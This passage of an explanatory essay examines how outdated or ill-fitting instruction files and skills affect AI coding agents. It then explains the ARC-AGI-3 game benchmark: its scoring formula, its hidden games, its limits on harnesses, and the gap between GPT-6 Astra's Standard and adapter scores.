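Unnecessary requirements can raise an agent's costs without making it more successful. Gloaguen and colleagues removed one section at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the instructions on testing, the cost of a task fell by 21 percent on the new tasks and 16 percent on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. The instructions may still be useful, since an extra test can catch a fault that the benchmark doesn't check for. The researchers recommend that people write only minimal requirements, such as which tools a project needs.

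### Outdated and ill-fitting instructions

A good instruction can still be wrong for the task at hand. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that, on command-line tasks, skills fail when the agent retrieves the wrong one, uses one in the wrong setting, follows one too rigidly or has to rethink the task as it goes. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that skills brought limited gains on SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software projects, and made some results worse by conflicting with the project they were used in.

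Instructions can also go out of date. The ETH researchers paired each context file with the code from the same time, so the files were as current as the developers had kept them. SkillsBench's reviewers checked its skills for errors. Neither study can show how a file that nobody has updated for two years would affect an agent.

Agents readily follow written instructions, and this is the best available clue to how outdated instructions would affect them. An agent that uses uv only because the instruction file mentions it would presumably also try an installer that the project had since dropped. Xu and colleagues' tests on altered inputs also suggest that faulty instructions can hurt performance, since changes to the written procedures did the most harm on one of their two benchmarks.

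As with false tool descriptions, an outdated instruction is more dangerous when it causes no error. If the developers of parcel-tracker replace "make generate" with another command and forget to update AGENTS.md, the old command fails and the agent can look for the new one. But if a hospital switches to a blood test with a different normal range and the script in the merge-lab-results skill still uses the old range, the script runs without error and flags the wrong patients.

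Unlike XCON, which had to follow its rules, a language model can ignore a skill. When Liu and colleagues removed the curated skills from the collection, Claude loaded a skill in only 16 percent of runs, compared with 38 percent for Kimi and 55 percent for Qwen. Claude's score stayed slightly above its score without skills. However, Claude also ignored many of the curated skills when they were available.

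Li and colleagues propose that every skill should state where it applies, how much work it will take and what simpler method to use if it fails. An agent could then compare those limits with the task before using the skill. This would help more with skills that take more work than the task needs than with outdated ones, because the stated limits can also go out of date. Someone still has to maintain them, as DEC's staff did with XCON's rules.

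## ARC-AGI-3: games the developers have not seen

The people who wrote SkillsBench's skills, AutoAscend's strategies and RAD's lane changes all knew roughly what their agents would face. Developers don't have this knowledge for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games, only 25 of which are public. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The hidden games are new to an agent's developers as well as to the agent, so the benchmark comes close to testing what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization.

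### How the games work

A game shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the possible actions are five keys, an undo and a click on one cell, and each game offers some of these. The action set is larger than it sounds, because a click can land on any of the 4,096 cells. In ARC Prize's *benchmarking agent*, the model gives the click's position as two numbers from 0 to 63. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on ideas that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and can collide.

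Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score compares the agent's number of moves with a human's. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the agent's number of moves and h is the number that a middling player needed, among those who finished the level. Thinking is free. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25 percent for the level. ARC Prize stops agents at five times the human number to save money, so an agent that finishes only just in time gets 4 percent.

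Later levels also count for more: the second has twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels. An agent matches the human on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many moves on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75/15 = 0.32

or 32 percent, although it finished four levels out of five. Most people wouldn't score 100 percent either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

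### Discovering the rules of tu93

The public game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player doesn't know that. A sensible first step is to press each key once and compare the screen before and after. If the same patch of colour shifts every time, it is probably the player's piece. If a key has no effect, a wall may be in the way. After a few experiments, the player can start looking for a route and for whatever ends the level.

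ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model played this game in the log-file harness that Fox and colleagues also used for NetHack. The harness lets the model write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one with rules for combat and another that modelled the patrols. Planning has to account for the patrols because a cell that is empty now may be occupied by the time the piece gets there. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what appeared on the screen, so it could detect wrong rules.

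The finished programs seem very similar to AutoAscend's strategies, except that Astra worked out its rules during play. *VISTA* and *Schema*, two recent harness papers, emphasise that later levels reuse earlier rules in new combinations, so a player who forgets the first level's rules has to discover them again.

### What hidden games rule out

A developer could help an agent with tu93 by giving it a map of the maze, but that map is useless in any other game. More general advice, such as "press every key once before you do anything else", would help in many games of this type but not in accounting. Better memory could help in both the games and accounting.

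A map of a known game does not help an agent play a hidden one, and ARC Prize's rules exclude game-playing advice from official results. So if the same model scores differently on the same hidden games with two sets of software, the difference should come mainly from general support such as memory. Few researchers can run this comparison, because the 110 hidden games are not available for general academic use (*Schema*, 2026). *Schema* uses the 25 public games instead, which contain 183 levels, as does *VISTA* (2026).

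Keeping the games hidden doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. They can have a model generate and solve large numbers of similar puzzles, and ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told the model which number meant which colour.

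Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, about four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove that it happened. Such training would be learned preparation rather than hand-written knowledge, but it would also make the games less new to the model.

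### Why ARC Prize limits hand-built harnesses

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a score should measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into preparing it. Human testers got no strategy briefing or outside tools, so ARC Prize gives models neither. It tells them little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

To show how little a score on the public games can mean, ARC Prize published a "harness" that replays human solutions. It scores 100 percent on those games according to the paper, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what is apparently the same program at 95.3 percent. OpenClaw, a general harness that ARC Prize adapted with memory and code execution, scored 5.2 percent on the same games in May 2026, so memory and code execution were clearly not enough on their own for a high score at that point.

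ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A team from Duke University, which included Fox, let the model run Python code to search its own history of moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without this harness and 97.1 percent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

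The paper concludes that gains from specially engineered harnesses on familiar games don't transfer to unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also describes the 97.1 percent as the result on a known game. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the researchers' targets. If the researchers hadn't seen either of them, the harness worked very well on one new game and didn't help on another, which is a more mixed result. Comparing the average score on the three familiar games with the average on the other 22 would give better evidence than comparing one pair of games.

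Results from contests on hidden games are also mixed. In a 2025 preview contest, ARC Prize let entrants see three games and scored their agents on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and searched among those first. It scored 12.58 percent and completed 18 levels. Its developer had built in the assumption that actions with a visible effect are worth trying in this type of game, and this carried over to the hidden games to some extent.

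In the 2026 contest, however, ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entry's top-scoring run used a setting that disables all its additions. The entrant also found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard results. A single entry doesn't show that additions usually fail, but it does show why a developer shouldn't choose them by testing on public games alone.

### What the model is allowed to remember

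OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, and found that it limited the model's memory in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 screens fit. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 moves, so an agent could lose the record of its start before finishing the level.

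OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is plausible, because any player who had to work out tu93 again before every move would do badly.

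The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The comparison isn't fair, because the first score comes from the public games and Opus 5's official score comes from hidden ones. It is also unclear which set is harder. The benchmark's paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

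In his response, reported in the same Decoder article, Chollet rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even though they make companies harder to compare, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly stated.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on 55 of the hidden games, tested with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds context management that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

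| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The adapter was also cheaper every time, and about 3.7 times faster in games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

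Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness can keep. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since ARC Prize normally uses a single run per setting.

Notes can hold a lot of information. In s5i5, a public game played by clicking, ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a kind of shorthand, with one short line recording where to click to shorten one part of a mechanism, lengthen another or rotate it. But a note contains only what the model thought worth writing down, so if it later needs to know why it rejected some other rule, the reason may be lost.

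ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapter result measures how well Astra does with the features OpenAI built for it, and another company's adapter may work differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to Sol's 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8, still a very large improvement.

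The gap between Astra's two scores is not evidence that hand-written game knowledge helps. The adapter contains no maps, rules or strategies, and OpenAI uses the same features for programming and ordinary conversation. By contrast, some of the routines that Cupiał and colleagues wrote for NetHack, such as "leave the shop", are useful only in games that have shops. Astra had to discover the rules of the hidden games under both conditions, but with the adapter it could keep more of what it discovered.

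The size of the gap may be specific to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains them with their earlier reasoning available, and the Standard harness removes that reasoning. Game length also matters. Liu tested memory only on very short tasks, whereas one of Astra's notes comes from frame 708 of a game.

### Scores since September

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that other companies soon caught up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 percent on 13 October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent. The table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without separating the two harnesses, so these scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

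Many other models still score very low. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 and 81.7 percent on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use static puzzles, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 percent. A hand-built harness might help models like these a great deal, but it can barely raise the score of a model already close to 100 percent.

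Even a perfect score would show only that an agent can handle a narrow kind of surprise. The rules of each game are new, but the grid and the possible actions are always the same, and the same moves always have the same results. Agents can also undo moves, which a delivery robot that meets an armed police operation cannot do. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.
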